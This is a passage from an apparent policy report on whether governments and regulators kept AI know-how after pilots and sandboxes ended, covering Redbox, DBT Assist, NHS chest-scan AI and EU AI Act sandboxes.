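The NAO could measure the adoption rate by asking each body in its survey to name its pilots, then checking the same list two years later. Re:State could ask AI users whether they had taken part in an official trial and whether a colleague could take over the work if they left. The Public Accounts Committee could ask DSIT for a list of closed pilots, why each one ended, and any departments that had used the findings.

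None of these measures would directly show whether a department can scrutinise an AI product. To test this, its staff would need to be given an unfamiliar assistant and asked to check the supplier's accuracy claims, the same kind of test a regulator's staff would need.

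## What became of individual government AI projects

Finding out what lasts after a trial requires following individual projects. Each project here could leave behind a working tool, its code, the people who built it and what they had learned, and these often had different outcomes.

### Redbox and its offshoot

The best-known British case is Redbox, a chatbot from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that builds and tests AI tools for public bodies. Civil servants could ask a large language model questions and upload documents for it to summarise or redraft. According to DSIT's *Redbox*, an official transparency record from April 2025, staff previously had no approved way to use such models on sensitive documents, and the Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. i.AI built the tool without an outside supplier and published the code.

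i.AI's engineers deliberately added as little as possible to the underlying models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That probably made Redbox quick to build. It also made Redbox easy to replace once Microsoft and Google were selling similar assistants to departments.

More than 6,000 people used Redbox for a total of 150,000 chats, according to *Building better government*, i.AI's page about its projects. That is about 25 chats per person, so many users must have used it only occasionally. i.AI announced Redbox's closure in October 2025 and retired the code in December. It said that Copilot and Gemini were now widely available in government and that it wanted to work on projects that helped the public more directly. Similar tools also came with Microsoft packages the government had already bought, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*.

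Redbox's developers stayed in government, according to Neowin, moving to i.AI's other tools and to GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions about government services. GDS was already testing GOV.UK Chat by January 2024, so it did not come out of Redbox, but it gave people with the same skills another place to use them. In the first weeks after its quiet release in 2026, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

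People outside i.AI had some of the know-how from the start. NHS England's *Redbox Copilot* describes how NHS data scientists joined a cross-departmental team and worked on getting the chatbot to cite correct sources for its statements.

The trade department, DBT, ran its own copy of Redbox. Joint workshops, a secondment and shared code got it working within a month in 2024 (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026, *From Redbox to DBT Assist*). Over the next two years the department changed its version, now called DBT Assist, so much that the retirement of i.AI's code made little difference.

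DBT Assist used to open with a blank chat, but users now choose a tool for a particular job, such as checking whether advice to a minister argues its case clearly, or pulling information about a company out of internal databases. DBT staff already did these jobs, so the tool fitted into existing routines, which also helped US cities to keep using a letter they had tested. The department also had a team responsible for its version. Because it had taken back its Copilot licences after the cross-government trial, its staff had more reason than most to want a tool of their own.

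There is little evidence that DBT Assist works well, mainly the team's own account and praise from one policy adviser, with no figures for use or time saved. But the tool seems to have continued after a reorganisation, because Apolitical's *DBT Assist* still describes it in the present tense after the department changed its name in July 2026.

### The other tools from the Incubator for AI

In spring 2026 Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, wrote to a parliamentary committee that DSIT had closed several internal pilots. Global Government Forum lists Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, which helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice; Medguard, which supported pharmacists; and Redbox, which i.AI had already retired months earlier. Murray wrote that the pilots had succeeded in showing what AI could do, but that "several of these are now superseded by more modern,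 widely available platforms".

That is plausible for Parlex. i.AI had extended it to the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's office only in November 2025, and it reached more than 700 active users before the closure. i.AI also published a connector that lets other language models search the parliamentary record, so an official with a commercial chatbot can still do much of what Parlex did if their department installs the connector. Lex, i.AI's tool for searching legislation, works in a similar way. The government maintains the searchable data and staff use their own AI assistant, which may be a better division of labour than building a whole chatbot.

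The minister's reason fits Caddy and Medguard less well. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill's *Whitehall and AI* describes how Caddy drew its answers from Citizens Advice's own material and from GOV.UK. Someone would need to set up and maintain a similar link to approved sources for a general chatbot. Murray's other reason, that closing the pilots would free expert staff to work on social housing and education, may explain these two closures better. Both tools' users also worked outside central government, so a charity or the health service would probably have had to run a lasting version.

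DSIT kept Consult and Extract. Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes, which government has to do with or without AI. i.AI estimates that doing this by hand costs about £20 million a year.

i.AI tested Consult more thoroughly than most of its tools, and *Insights*, its list of publications, summarises the results. When DWP consulted on benefit reform, 125 reviewers checked over 85,000 responses and left Consult's choice of themes unchanged for 73% of them. In a review of the water industry, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts on 83% of responses. This comparison is generous, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one, and the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. On a smaller exercise at DSIT, staff found the main themes faster but still had to read all 800 responses to write their report.

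The savings claimed for Consult have grown faster than its use. i.AI reported savings of over half a million pounds from 26 consultations, or about £20,000 each. DSIT later reported 38 consultations in ten departments and savings of "millions of pounds". At the earlier average, 38 consultations would have saved about £730,000. The later consultations may have been much larger, or DSIT may have calculated the savings differently. DSIT plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, two years after the first live test.

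Extract turns old planning maps and documents into digital data. i.AI developed it with a digital planning programme at the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG), which already worked with councils. Every planning authority in England can now use it for free, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026). In MHCLG's *Extract* (2026), the team says its main early lesson was that it made real progress only when its members went into planning offices and worked alongside the staff who create the records.

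The evaluation of Extract estimated smaller time savings than DSIT had publicised. DSIT had reported from early tests that the tool could do in under a minute a task that took one to two hours by hand. In *Extract evaluation*, i.AI studied more than 400 records, did research with over 30 planning authorities, and estimated that the tool would cut the total time by about half. Both figures could be right, since the first covers the software's part of the job and the second includes the time people spend checking and correcting, but a council that planned its staffing around the first would have too few staff.

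i.AI has since moved from building planning software to buying it. *Building better planning* describes a contract for a tool that gives planning officers an initial assessment of small applications, such as house extensions. i.AI used new purchasing rules that let it judge suppliers on live demonstrations as well as paperwork. In February 2026 it chose Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI firm Faculty, and three councils began trials in May. People who have built a planning tool themselves should be better judges of such a demonstration, though most of the knowledge about the new product will stay with the companies.

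### The welfare department's dropped prototypes

DWP's discontinued tools left behind much less public material. Its annual report had presented two of them, A-cubed and Aigent, as successes. A-cubed was meant to help Jobcentre staff steer people towards work, and Aigent was meant to speed up claims for a disability benefit. Tech Monitor reports that the Guardian needed freedom of information requests to learn that DWP had dropped these and four other prototypes.

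As far as the reports show, commercial products had not overtaken these tools. Officials struggled to make the tools reliable, test them properly and prepare them for large numbers of users, and wrote of "frustrations and false starts". DWP replied that it never expected every pilot to go further. That is fair, since a department whose prototypes all succeeded would probably be trying only safe ideas.

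The secrecy is harder to defend, because another department with a similar idea could have read about A-cubed in the annual report and copied it without learning why DWP had abandoned it. Whatever DWP's own staff learned may still be in the department, but reports of the closures don't cover what happened to the code or the team.

### AI reading of chest scans

One tool did spread in the English health service (NHS). In 2023 its national body, NHS England, launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts. The money paid for software that examines chest X-rays and CT scans, for example to flag urgent cases or possible signs of lung cancer. A member of staff still reads every scan first and makes the decision.

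Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed ten of the 12 networks through 51 interviews, 57 meetings and 166 documents. The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. In the three networks they studied most closely, contracts were signed between March and September 2024. The tools were working in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024, and in 43 by June 2025. The evaluation may understate the difficulties, because one of the two missing networks was struggling so badly that it felt unable to take part.

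Most of the delay came from procurement and installation rather than from the AI itself. Losing bidders challenged decisions, sometimes through legal action. The networks chose the products but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Trusts ran different imaging systems, so engineers often had to connect the software separately at each one. Many trusts would not accept another trust's safety paperwork. Progress was faster and smoother where a project manager did this work full-time than where clinical staff fitted it around their usual duties.

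Some members of the purchasing panels told the researchers that they didn't know enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Sixteen companies bid in the ten networks, and two won all the contracts. These suppliers also trained the hospital staff who would train their colleagues. The two firms therefore hold much of the technical knowledge, while the trusts know how to connect such a tool, approve it and fit it into radiologists' work. One network used the programme to move its trusts to a common imaging system, which should help with any later product.

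Because the software arrived late, the researchers could not study its everyday use, its effect on patients or its costs. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a second phase that would study all three, with licence fees and staff time included in the costs.

Officials now present the programme as a success. By July 2026 the tools were in everyday use at 64 trusts and supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), which introduces a podcast with the NHS official in charge. Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports that in June ministers promised another £20 million to bring the tools to every trust by 2029.

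Eleven weeks before that promise, a randomised trial had found little benefit from one of the software's main uses, moving suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue. The trial, reported in Woznitza, Smith and colleagues' *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (2026), took place at five NHS trusts. The median wait for a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*, but patients did not reach a diagnosis or start treatment any sooner. Woznitza and colleagues advise hospitals not to use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays that family doctors request.

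The trial tested only the reordering, so it doesn't show that the whole programme failed. Hospitals also use the software to help spot disease, and the trial shows that those hospitals will need people to settle disagreements between the AI and radiologists. The AI and the radiologists' reports differed on 30% of the X-rays, and experts who reviewed those 28,261 cases found something that needed action in about a quarter of them.

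The AI scan readers spread because they had national funding and because radiology departments already had to report on every X-ray. Proof that patients benefited had little to do with it.

### The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars

The AI Exemplars were meant to find projects like this and help them grow. GDS's *The Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2025) describes three ways of running them. In one, a department owned and operated its tool with some central support, as the education ministry did with a store of content for teachers' AI tools.

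In its review ten months later, GDS reported that teams kept having the same trouble showing value early, getting through purchasing rules and finding usable data. Departments were also doing similar work in parallel, and central experts had too many projects to help any of them much. GDS concluded that it should back a small number of large projects, such as a national AI tutoring programme, and remove the shared obstacles once for everybody.

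The diagnosis is believable, partly because GDS was criticising its own programme. But the review doesn't report how many Exemplars went beyond a pilot, so it can't be used to calculate an adoption rate. It also presents the national expansion of AI diagnostics as an example of the Exemplars' lessons at work, but the fund behind those tools started two years before GDS announced the portfolio, so the programme can't explain much of their early spread.

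Fewer and larger projects should reduce duplication, and it makes sense to solve a purchasing problem once. But fewer departments will get to practise. If ability comes from repeated attempts at a problem, as Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock argue, one big programme may teach a central team a great deal and everyone else very little. A large project that the Prime Minister has announced is also harder to stop when the results disappoint.

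Central teams are vulnerable to reorganisation too. Six weeks after the review, a new round of changes broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from July 2026, gives the Cabinet Office the lead on AI adoption in the civil service and moves GDS to the culture department. i.AI had been working within GDS, but the fact sheet does not mention it, so it is unclear from that document whether the team would join the Cabinet Office or the culture department.

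### Cases from Brazil and California

In Brazil, an official developed a way of working with AI at one agency and then took it to another. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes an internal control office at the Federal District's health department. Its staff wrote legal documents, although many had trained in health care rather than law. Gomes taught them to use free versions of commercial chatbots, with rules on confidential data and compulsory human review. The average time to process a case fell by 18% in 2024, from 17.9 days in 2023. Gomes then took the method to the economic development department, where the average time fell by half in 2025.

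Gomes designed the method, taught it, managed both offices and signed the report on the first office. There was no comparison group, and 2023 was an unusual year for the health office, which had to rush through a batch of cases that were about to expire. The gains may be real, but other changes could have caused part of them.

The Federal District's school of government turned the method into an official 20-hour course, open to civil servants from any department. The method therefore has a permanent place in civil service training as well as an advocate. A better test of the course would be whether someone other than Gomes can teach it with similar results. It would also help to know how quickly the health office processed cases after Gomes left.

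Long Beach, California, stopped much earlier, pausing the launch of Ask Elby, a chatbot for residents, after test users gave it middling ratings. Government Technology reports that Ryan Kurtzman, the city's technology partnerships officer, told other public bodies in a conference session on lessons from failure that the chatbot was not noticeably better than ordinary search. New York kept its business chatbot running for almost two years after journalists had exposed its errors.

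### Whether closing a tool is a failure

The government had good reason to scrap Redbox soon after building the chatbot for thousands of staff. Departments had no comparable tool when it was built, but alternatives later became available. Keeping Redbox going would have taken a lot of skilled labour, since i.AI was releasing a new version more than once a week, and those engineers could instead do work that Microsoft would not.

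The case for closing Redbox would be stronger if i.AI had justified it with results. Its evaluators were comparing Redbox with Copilot in early 2025, but its project page attributes the closure to commercial tools becoming available, without claiming they had proved better or cheaper. Redbox also let users choose between models from three companies. A government with its own working chatbot can threaten to leave a supplier, and it loses some of that bargaining power when the chatbot closes. The published code helps only a little, because the models it was written for are out of date.

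DBT's experience suggests that commercial products could replace Redbox's general chat, but not a tool built around one department's documents and procedures. However, DBT needed its own technical team for such a tool, and if every department had done the same, they would have created much of the duplication that GDS complained about.

Aiyar-Majeed and Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that officials and politicians must tolerate some failed pilots. They also wanted a consistent measure of success for deciding which tools to extend and which to drop. Murray's letter gives general reasons, such as public impact, but no such measure. Without one, it is hard to tell a tool that was no longer needed from a useful tool that had lost its sponsor. Redbox looks like the first kind, while Caddy and Medguard could be either.

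### What the government chose to keep

DSIT is relying on the AI Knowledge Hub, a website that i.AI launched in May 2025, to preserve the lessons of its closed pilots. The site publishes how-to guides, tools and prompts drawn from government projects, so that new teams don't have to start from scratch. i.AI counted over 100,000 page views between November 2025 and March 2026, about 20,000 a month.

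Page views show that people are visiting, but not how many or whether any of them changed anything as a result. The European Commission's unread archive of evaluations shows that published lessons can go unused. i.AI could find out more by asking each new project team which entries it used and what it changed because of them.

The Hub is still becoming more important. According to DSIT's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026), the department dropped plans to publish separate guidance on buying AI responsibly and decided to use the Hub instead. The website needs an owner who will correct outdated advice, especially about products that change every few months, but the break-up of DSIT has made its ownership less certain.

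i.AI has also published the code for Redbox, Lex and Minute, a note-taking tool that 400 people in 22 councils had tried, and it plans to publish Extract's code by the end of 2026. DBT's copy of Redbox is the only case of another body reusing such code that is documented in any detail. DBT needed workshops and a seconded employee as well as the software, so publishing code may achieve little unless someone who knows it can spend time with the new users.

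### Who held the know-how

The cases differ in who understood the tool and in whether an established service took it over.

| Project | Who held most of the know-how | Did an existing service take it over? | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redbox | i.AI, with help from other bodies | No | Closed, and its staff moved to other projects |
| DBT Assist | A team in the trade department | Yes, for tasks such as checking advice to ministers | In use |
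| Parlex | i.AI | No | Closed, with its search connector public |
| Consult | i.AI | Partly, as departments use it but i.AI develops it | In testing, with wider access planned from 2027 |
| Extract | i.AI and the housing ministry | Yes, council planning | Available across England |
| A-cubed and Aigent | The welfare department, as far as is known | No | Dropped |
| Chest scan software | Suppliers for the technology, hospitals for its use | Yes, radiology | In use at 64 trusts |
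| Brazilian training method | One official, then a government school | Yes, two control offices and an official course | Reported gains up to the end of 2025 |

Being part of an established service seems to matter more for a tool's survival than who understands the technology. The chest scan software spread furthest, although two suppliers held much of the technical knowledge. i.AI understood Redbox and Parlex thoroughly, but both closed. For state capacity, who understands the technology seems to matter more. If a supplier withdrew its scan reader, the trusts would have to buy another, while the trade department could probably rebuild DBT Assist on a different model.

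Fitting existing work did not guarantee survival. Parlex closed even though it helped officials prepare ministers for Parliament, which they have to do every week. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since managers are more willing to take over a tool that already works. The housing ministry might have dropped Extract if planners had hated it.

These cases are not a random sample of government AI projects. Most are British because i.AI writes about its work and Parliament asks questions. Successful projects also get more publicity, as the welfare prototypes showed. i.AI's director said in December 2024 that the team had tested 57 projects and taken 11 (19%) further. Those 11 were still being tested or scaled, and there is much less public information about the other 46.

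## What regulators learned from sandboxes

When a sandbox test ends, the firm takes its product away. The regulator keeps only what its staff remember or wrote down, and any guidance, test method or rule they changed because of the test.

### From application to exit report

The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) gives the fullest account of how an AI sandbox should run. It proposes common rules for every sandbox under the EU's AI Act. A firm applies with a form describing itself and its project. Its AI system must not be on the market yet, unless the firm is about to change it substantially. The authority has three months to decide, based on how much the firm needs the sandbox, how new and mature the system is, whether the project serves the public interest, and how much regulators could learn from it. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing.

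The firm and the authority then agree on a plan that specifies an end date, the legal requirements they will examine, the safeguards, and the arrangements for any test in real-world conditions. During the project, the authority keeps records and can ask the firm for more information.

The authority gives the firm an exit report within two months of the end of the sandbox project. The report covers the legal questions the two examined and how they resolved them, any serious incidents, and methods or benchmarks that others could reuse. It does not certify the product, and the firm still has to show through the usual assessment that its system complies with the Act.

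The authority must publish useful testing tools that come out of the sandbox, unless that would infringe someone's intellectual property, and it may publish findings that are not confidential. Rules change only if someone then decides to rewrite the guidance, or persuades the Commission or the legislature to amend the law.

| Stage | What the regulator can learn | How it can lose the lesson |
|---|---|---|
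| Application | Which products are coming, and which rules confuse firms | Nobody studies the applications it rejected |
| Plan | Which legal duties apply to a new kind of system, and how to test for them | The firm or a consultant designs the test |
| Supervised test | How the product fails in use | One official holds the knowledge and leaves |
| Exit report | A written account that other staff can use | The report stays confidential, or nobody reads it |
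| Guidance or rules | Whether its reading of the law works for other firms | Another body writes the rules, or has already settled them |

### The first sandbox

In *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and other financial firms, described a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The FCA opened the sandbox for applications in June 2016 and admitted two groups of firms a year.

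Each firm had a case officer at the FCA who helped design its test. The FCA could give a firm a restricted licence, waive a rule, offer individual guidance, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action. It used the restricted licence most often. It also set safeguards for each test. Firms that moved customers' money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing, and in most tests of automated financial advice a qualified adviser checked the output.

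The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups of firms. Of 146 applicants, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were testing a product. Three quarters of the first group completed their tests, and about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch. At least 40% of them had attracted investment during or after the test.

All of these figures describe the firms. The FCA hoped the sandbox would get ideas to market faster, help innovators raise money, bring more products to testing, and build consumer protection into those products. None of these goals concerned the FCA's own knowledge, though it called the sandbox an experiment for itself as well as for the firms.

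The same report gives some evidence of what the FCA learned. FCA staff saw banks refuse accounts to several sandbox firms, apparently without assessing them individually, and some firms had to change their tests as a result. The FCA already knew that banks were doing this, but the sandbox gave it a closer view. The FCA also found that small firms could hardly ever test a product as an insurer, because they could not meet its own requirements for becoming one. It said such firms could work with an established insurer and invited any that felt ready to get in touch. It promised to use what it had learned in policy and supervision but gave no example of a rule it had changed.

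The FCA also left each firm to write the final report on its own test. The draft EU rules give this job to the authority, which is better for learning because whoever writes the report has to work out what the test showed.

### What happened to the firms' funding

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of the British sandbox, examines whether the sandbox helped firms raise money. Using the firms' different entry dates, it compares how a firm's funding changed after entry with how funding changed at similar firms outside the sandbox.

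Firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The gains were largest for small and young firms, and more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, who would know least about a firm. An earlier version for the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is also titled *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020) and describes the data, which cover British financial technology firms from 2014 to 2019.

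The comparison with similar firms makes it less likely that the FCA had chosen firms that would have done well anyway, but it doesn't rule this out, because the FCA accepted only a third of applicants and chose them partly for being innovative and ready to test. The study also can't fully separate two explanations for the extra money. The FCA's guidance may have made the firms safer investments, or investors may have treated admission as a sign of quality.

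Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less from the sandbox, which supports the explanation that its main benefit was guidance on the rules. This is evidence that firms learned from the regulator, but the study did not try to measure what the regulator learned from them.

### Allen's objection

Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, starts from this gap in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). She argues that ten years of evidence shows that sandboxes benefit participating firms but reveals nothing about their effect on regulation. The FCA's report and the funding studies measured how firms fared, so even a perfect study of this kind could not show that a regulator had become better at its job.

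Allen also gives reason to expect that regulators learn little, because the firms they see are unrepresentative. A firm that designed its product to comply with existing law does not need a sandbox, and a firm that insists the law does not apply to it will stay away. This is another form of positive selection, and it is a serious problem for AI. A sandbox that gives priority to start-ups will teach officials little about the few large developers of the most capable models, except through products that smaller firms have built on those models.

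Another problem is what Allen calls cognitive capture. Officials want the firms they have chosen and nurtured to succeed, and if they also lack technical knowledge, they tend to accept a firm's own account of its product. So a regulator needs some oversight capacity before it can gain more from a sandbox. Officials who champion their firms may also be reluctant to share what they find with other regulators.

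Allen's most direct evidence comes from Canada, where the law professor Douglas Sarro studied sandboxes for crypto-asset trading platforms. Securities regulators kept supervising these platforms with sandbox tools long after the firms had formally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had harmed enough customers to attract public attention. Despite years of close contact with a new kind of firm, they did not get better at anticipating trouble. This evidence covers only one country and one industry, and crypto trading may be unusually hard to supervise.

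Sandboxes are also expensive. A 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance found that almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. It concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without any live testing. Allen infers that much of the learning happens when officials simply talk to firms, which does not require them to relax any rules. (British regulators have tried a joint advice service on AI that was not a sandbox, and a government fund, the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, has paid for other experiments.)

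Some of Allen's arguments are weaker for AI sandboxes in the EU. Allen mainly objects to relaxing rules that protect the public, but the AI Act mainly protects firms in sandboxes from fines, and they remain liable for any damage. Allen also doubted in early 2025 that generative AI would be very useful, and its progress since then has weakened that argument. Allen's points about learning don't depend on that doubt.

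### Guidance that came out of sandboxes

The best answer to Allen would be examples of regulators acting differently because of a sandbox. There are a few, and the AI examples are more convincing than the financial ones.

Spain opened its AI sandbox in 2025 and took in 12 high-risk systems, which are systems in areas such as hiring or medical devices that face the Act's strictest rules. In December 2025 its supervisory agency, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, which Marcelin attributes to this first experience. Firms that never entered the sandbox can also use them, which partly addresses Allen's complaint that sandboxes benefit a chosen few. It would be easier to judge how much the 12 systems shaped the guidelines if AESIA had published a draft written before the tests.

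Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, ran a simulated sandbox with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. Two start-ups took part. The authorities finished their report in March 2026, and an English version of Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) followed in April. In May they published a roadmap for firms that make medical devices containing AI, which must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026) describes the roadmap as a further product of the pilot.

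The German trial may also have shaped a routine. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), the results are an important basis for its permanent sandbox, and the agency planned to share them with state authorities so that they could set up their own. By July it was establishing the permanent sandbox, which its announcement of its role under the AI Act describes as the core of its support for innovation. Few of the pilots described so far had a permanent successor planned so soon. But two start-ups are a tiny sample, and in a simulation the authority never has to stop a real product. An academic network, ZEVEDI, also contributed recommendations to the report, so the regulator may not hold all the expertise behind it.

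Norway's data protection authority runs an AI sandbox on privacy law. In one early project, the country's welfare agency wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need extra help. The authority's exit report concluded that the agency could lawfully use such a model to support decisions, but that it was less clear whether the law allowed the agency to train the model on people's records. The authority could not close this gap in the law itself, since that would take legislation, so the lesson would have been lost if nobody in government had passed it on.

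These cases show that Allen's conclusion is too strong if it means that regulators learn nothing, but they do not show whether a sandbox was needed. The German authorities might have written the same roadmap after a few meetings with device makers, and no study has compared the two approaches.

The know-how in these examples is also mostly legal. Oversight includes knowing how two sets of rules fit together, and firms badly need guidance on this. But an official could write an excellent roadmap without being able to measure how often a model gives dangerous advice. The published results from Spain, Germany and Norway do not show whether the staff who ran these sandboxes can now test an AI system themselves.

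### How ready the EU's members were

The amendment gave member states an extra year, until August 2027, to have a sandbox running. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank (FPF, 2026).

In August 2025 the law professor Deirdre Ahern counted one country with a working sandbox, Spain. Five more were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Nine months later Spain still had the only one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

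The Commission is partly responsible for the delay. States had to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff before the common rules were final. The standards that spell out how to comply with the Act were also late. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025, updated edition) reports that only one, on firms' quality management, had appeared by October 2026. An authority that starts testing now must decide for itself what compliance looks like. This is harder for its staff, but they will probably learn more than they would by checking products against finished standards.

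A state that waits until the deadline to open its sandbox will learn too late to help most firms. If the sandbox opened on 2 August 2027 and the state took the three months that the draft allows for choosing participants, the first tests would begin in November. The Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from 2 December, and an exit report may come up to two months after a test ends, so the first lessons would arrive after other firms had to comply. Those lessons could still improve inspections, and they might help makers of AI built into regulated products, whose rules apply from August 2028.

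According to the law firm CMS, the amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, run a sandbox for the whole EU. This could spare small countries from building a scheme they can barely staff, but it could also concentrate practical experience in Brussels, as the British government's plan for fewer, larger AI projects may do in London. The Act also allows states to share a sandbox, which might be better for two or three small regulators if each sends its own staff to work on the tests.

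### Whether annual reports can carry lessons across borders

In principle, 26 other authorities could learn from a mistake that one authority makes with a medical chatbot. Exit reports would be the most useful way to pass on such details, but firms can withhold them, and firms whose tests went badly have the most reason to do so, even though their reports would teach the most. Under the Act, the Commission and the European AI Board, on which member states sit, may read an exit report only if the firm agrees. The public may read it only if both the firm and the authority agree (*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, ai-act-law.eu).

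Each authority that runs a sandbox must report every year to the AI Office and the Board on the sandbox's progress and results, including good practice, incidents and lessons learned. These reports may inform changes to the Act. Under the draft rules, the authorities would follow a template from the Board, and the reports would appear on a single public website. An authority does not need a firm's permission to write its report, but it must still protect confidential information.

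The duty to publish a yearly report is an advantage over earlier sandboxes, most of which did not have to report to anyone abroad. A common template would also let readers compare countries. But a yearly summary is likely to leave out details that an inspector needs, such as the questions that exposed a fault. The duty also ends with publication, so nobody has to read another country's report or respond to it.

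In 2020 the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of financial regulators from many countries, tried a more ambitious kind of cooperation by inviting firms to test a product in several countries at once. Allen recounts that 38 applied, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing. There has been no second round. One obstacle was that firms had to meet the entry criteria of every country where they wanted to test. EU members all apply the same AI Act, so they should find it easier to use each other's lessons than the financial regulators did.

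A shared law does not remove the rivalry Allen describes. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have far more resources than others, and that firms may look for the least strict sandbox. A government that wants to attract start-ups has little reason to publicise that its test missed a fault.

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed non-binding common principles for sandboxes of every kind. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the text encourages cross-border tests, gives guidance on collecting and analysing results, and calls for joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes. When the Commission proposed the principles in September, Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argued that they were more than an administrative exercise and could help to build a shared European culture of innovation.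 That would be useful to firms, but whether it also strengthens regulators depends largely on whether evaluations under the joint guidance cover what the authorities themselves learned.

### What a regulator's report would have to contain

Under the draft EU rules, sandbox reports would include some of the right information, such as how the authority resolved each legal question and which methods others could reuse. But the firm's success could explain most of what a report contains. To show that the authority had learned something, the report would also need to record what staff believed before the test and how their views changed.

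Suppose a start-up brings a tool that ranks job applicants to a sandbox. Before the test, the staff write down that they expect it to disadvantage older people, and they choose a check that compares scores after removing dates of birth. The tool passes, but a second check shows that it has been inferring age from graduation dates. A useful report would include the first check and explain why it missed the problem, because another regulator would probably make the same mistake.

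To show what a regulator learned, a sandbox report would have to name who did the work. If the start-up designed the checks and the officials only read the results, the start-up kept the know-how when it left. The report could state which tests the authority's own staff ran, whether they found any fault that the start-up had not disclosed, and how many of those staff had permanent posts.

Staff should then record what each lesson changed. In the example, they would identify the inspection procedure that now includes the second check, the date of the change, and the official responsible for keeping the procedure up to date. If they decided to change nothing, they should give the reason. An annual report could also list the lessons the authority had adopted from other countries, which would give its officials a motive to read other countries' lessons.

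To address Allen's point about unrepresentative firms, the authority could describe the applicants it rejected and the kinds of firm that never applied, and explain how it learns about their products. It could also report the staff hours it spent on the sandbox, so that others could judge whether interviewing firms would have taught it as much in less time.

Someone with a reason to do a later check would have to carry it out. The draft allows an authority to follow up with former participants, but this is voluntary and concerns the effects on the firms and on AI uptake. The AI Board could instead test each authority's staff on an unfamiliar product two years later and publish the results. Most of the results would be about the authority, so a firm's wish for secrecy would seldom justify withholding them.

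## Regulators' funded projects and the joint AI advice service

Most studies of sandboxes have measured how firms fared, but evaluations of two British schemes also covered what the regulators gained. One, the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, pays regulators and local councils to try new ways of regulating. The other, the AI and Digital Hub, was a year-long pilot in which four regulators jointly answered firms' questions.

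### Money for regulators to experiment

Regulators often have little money for trying things out. Some pay for compliance checks on a technology from its licence fees, which leaves little for a project that may fail. The British government started the Pioneer Fund in 2018 to fill this gap. Kotecha, Link and Stevens (2025) report in *Evaluation of the Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Round 3)* that it awarded up to £10 million to 14 projects in its first round, £3.7 million to 21 in its second and £12 million to 24 in its third. These awards averaged roughly £710,000, £180,000 and £500,000 per project. The fund accepted that a project might not produce anything that worked.

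Several third-round projects concerned AI. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, wanted a method for dealing with AI tools that advise doctors. It distinguished explainability (which factors an algorithm considered and how much weight it gave them) from interpretability (how well a doctor can understand what the result means for a particular case). In another project, the MHRA studied whether computer-generated patient data could enlarge small clinical trials or replace a control group. The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency ran the first sandbox by British nuclear regulators, which covered two uses of AI in the nuclear industry. They kept their advice to firms separate from later regulatory decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, led the research that preceded the AI and Digital Hub.

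### How the evaluators tested the claims

Kotecha, Link and Stevens of NatCen, a social research institute, used contribution analysis, a way of judging whether a programme helped to cause a result when there is no comparison group. Evaluators first write down how the programme is supposed to work as a set of claims, each naming an outcome, what the programme provided, and the steps that connect the two. They then gather evidence on each step, look for other explanations and revise the claims.

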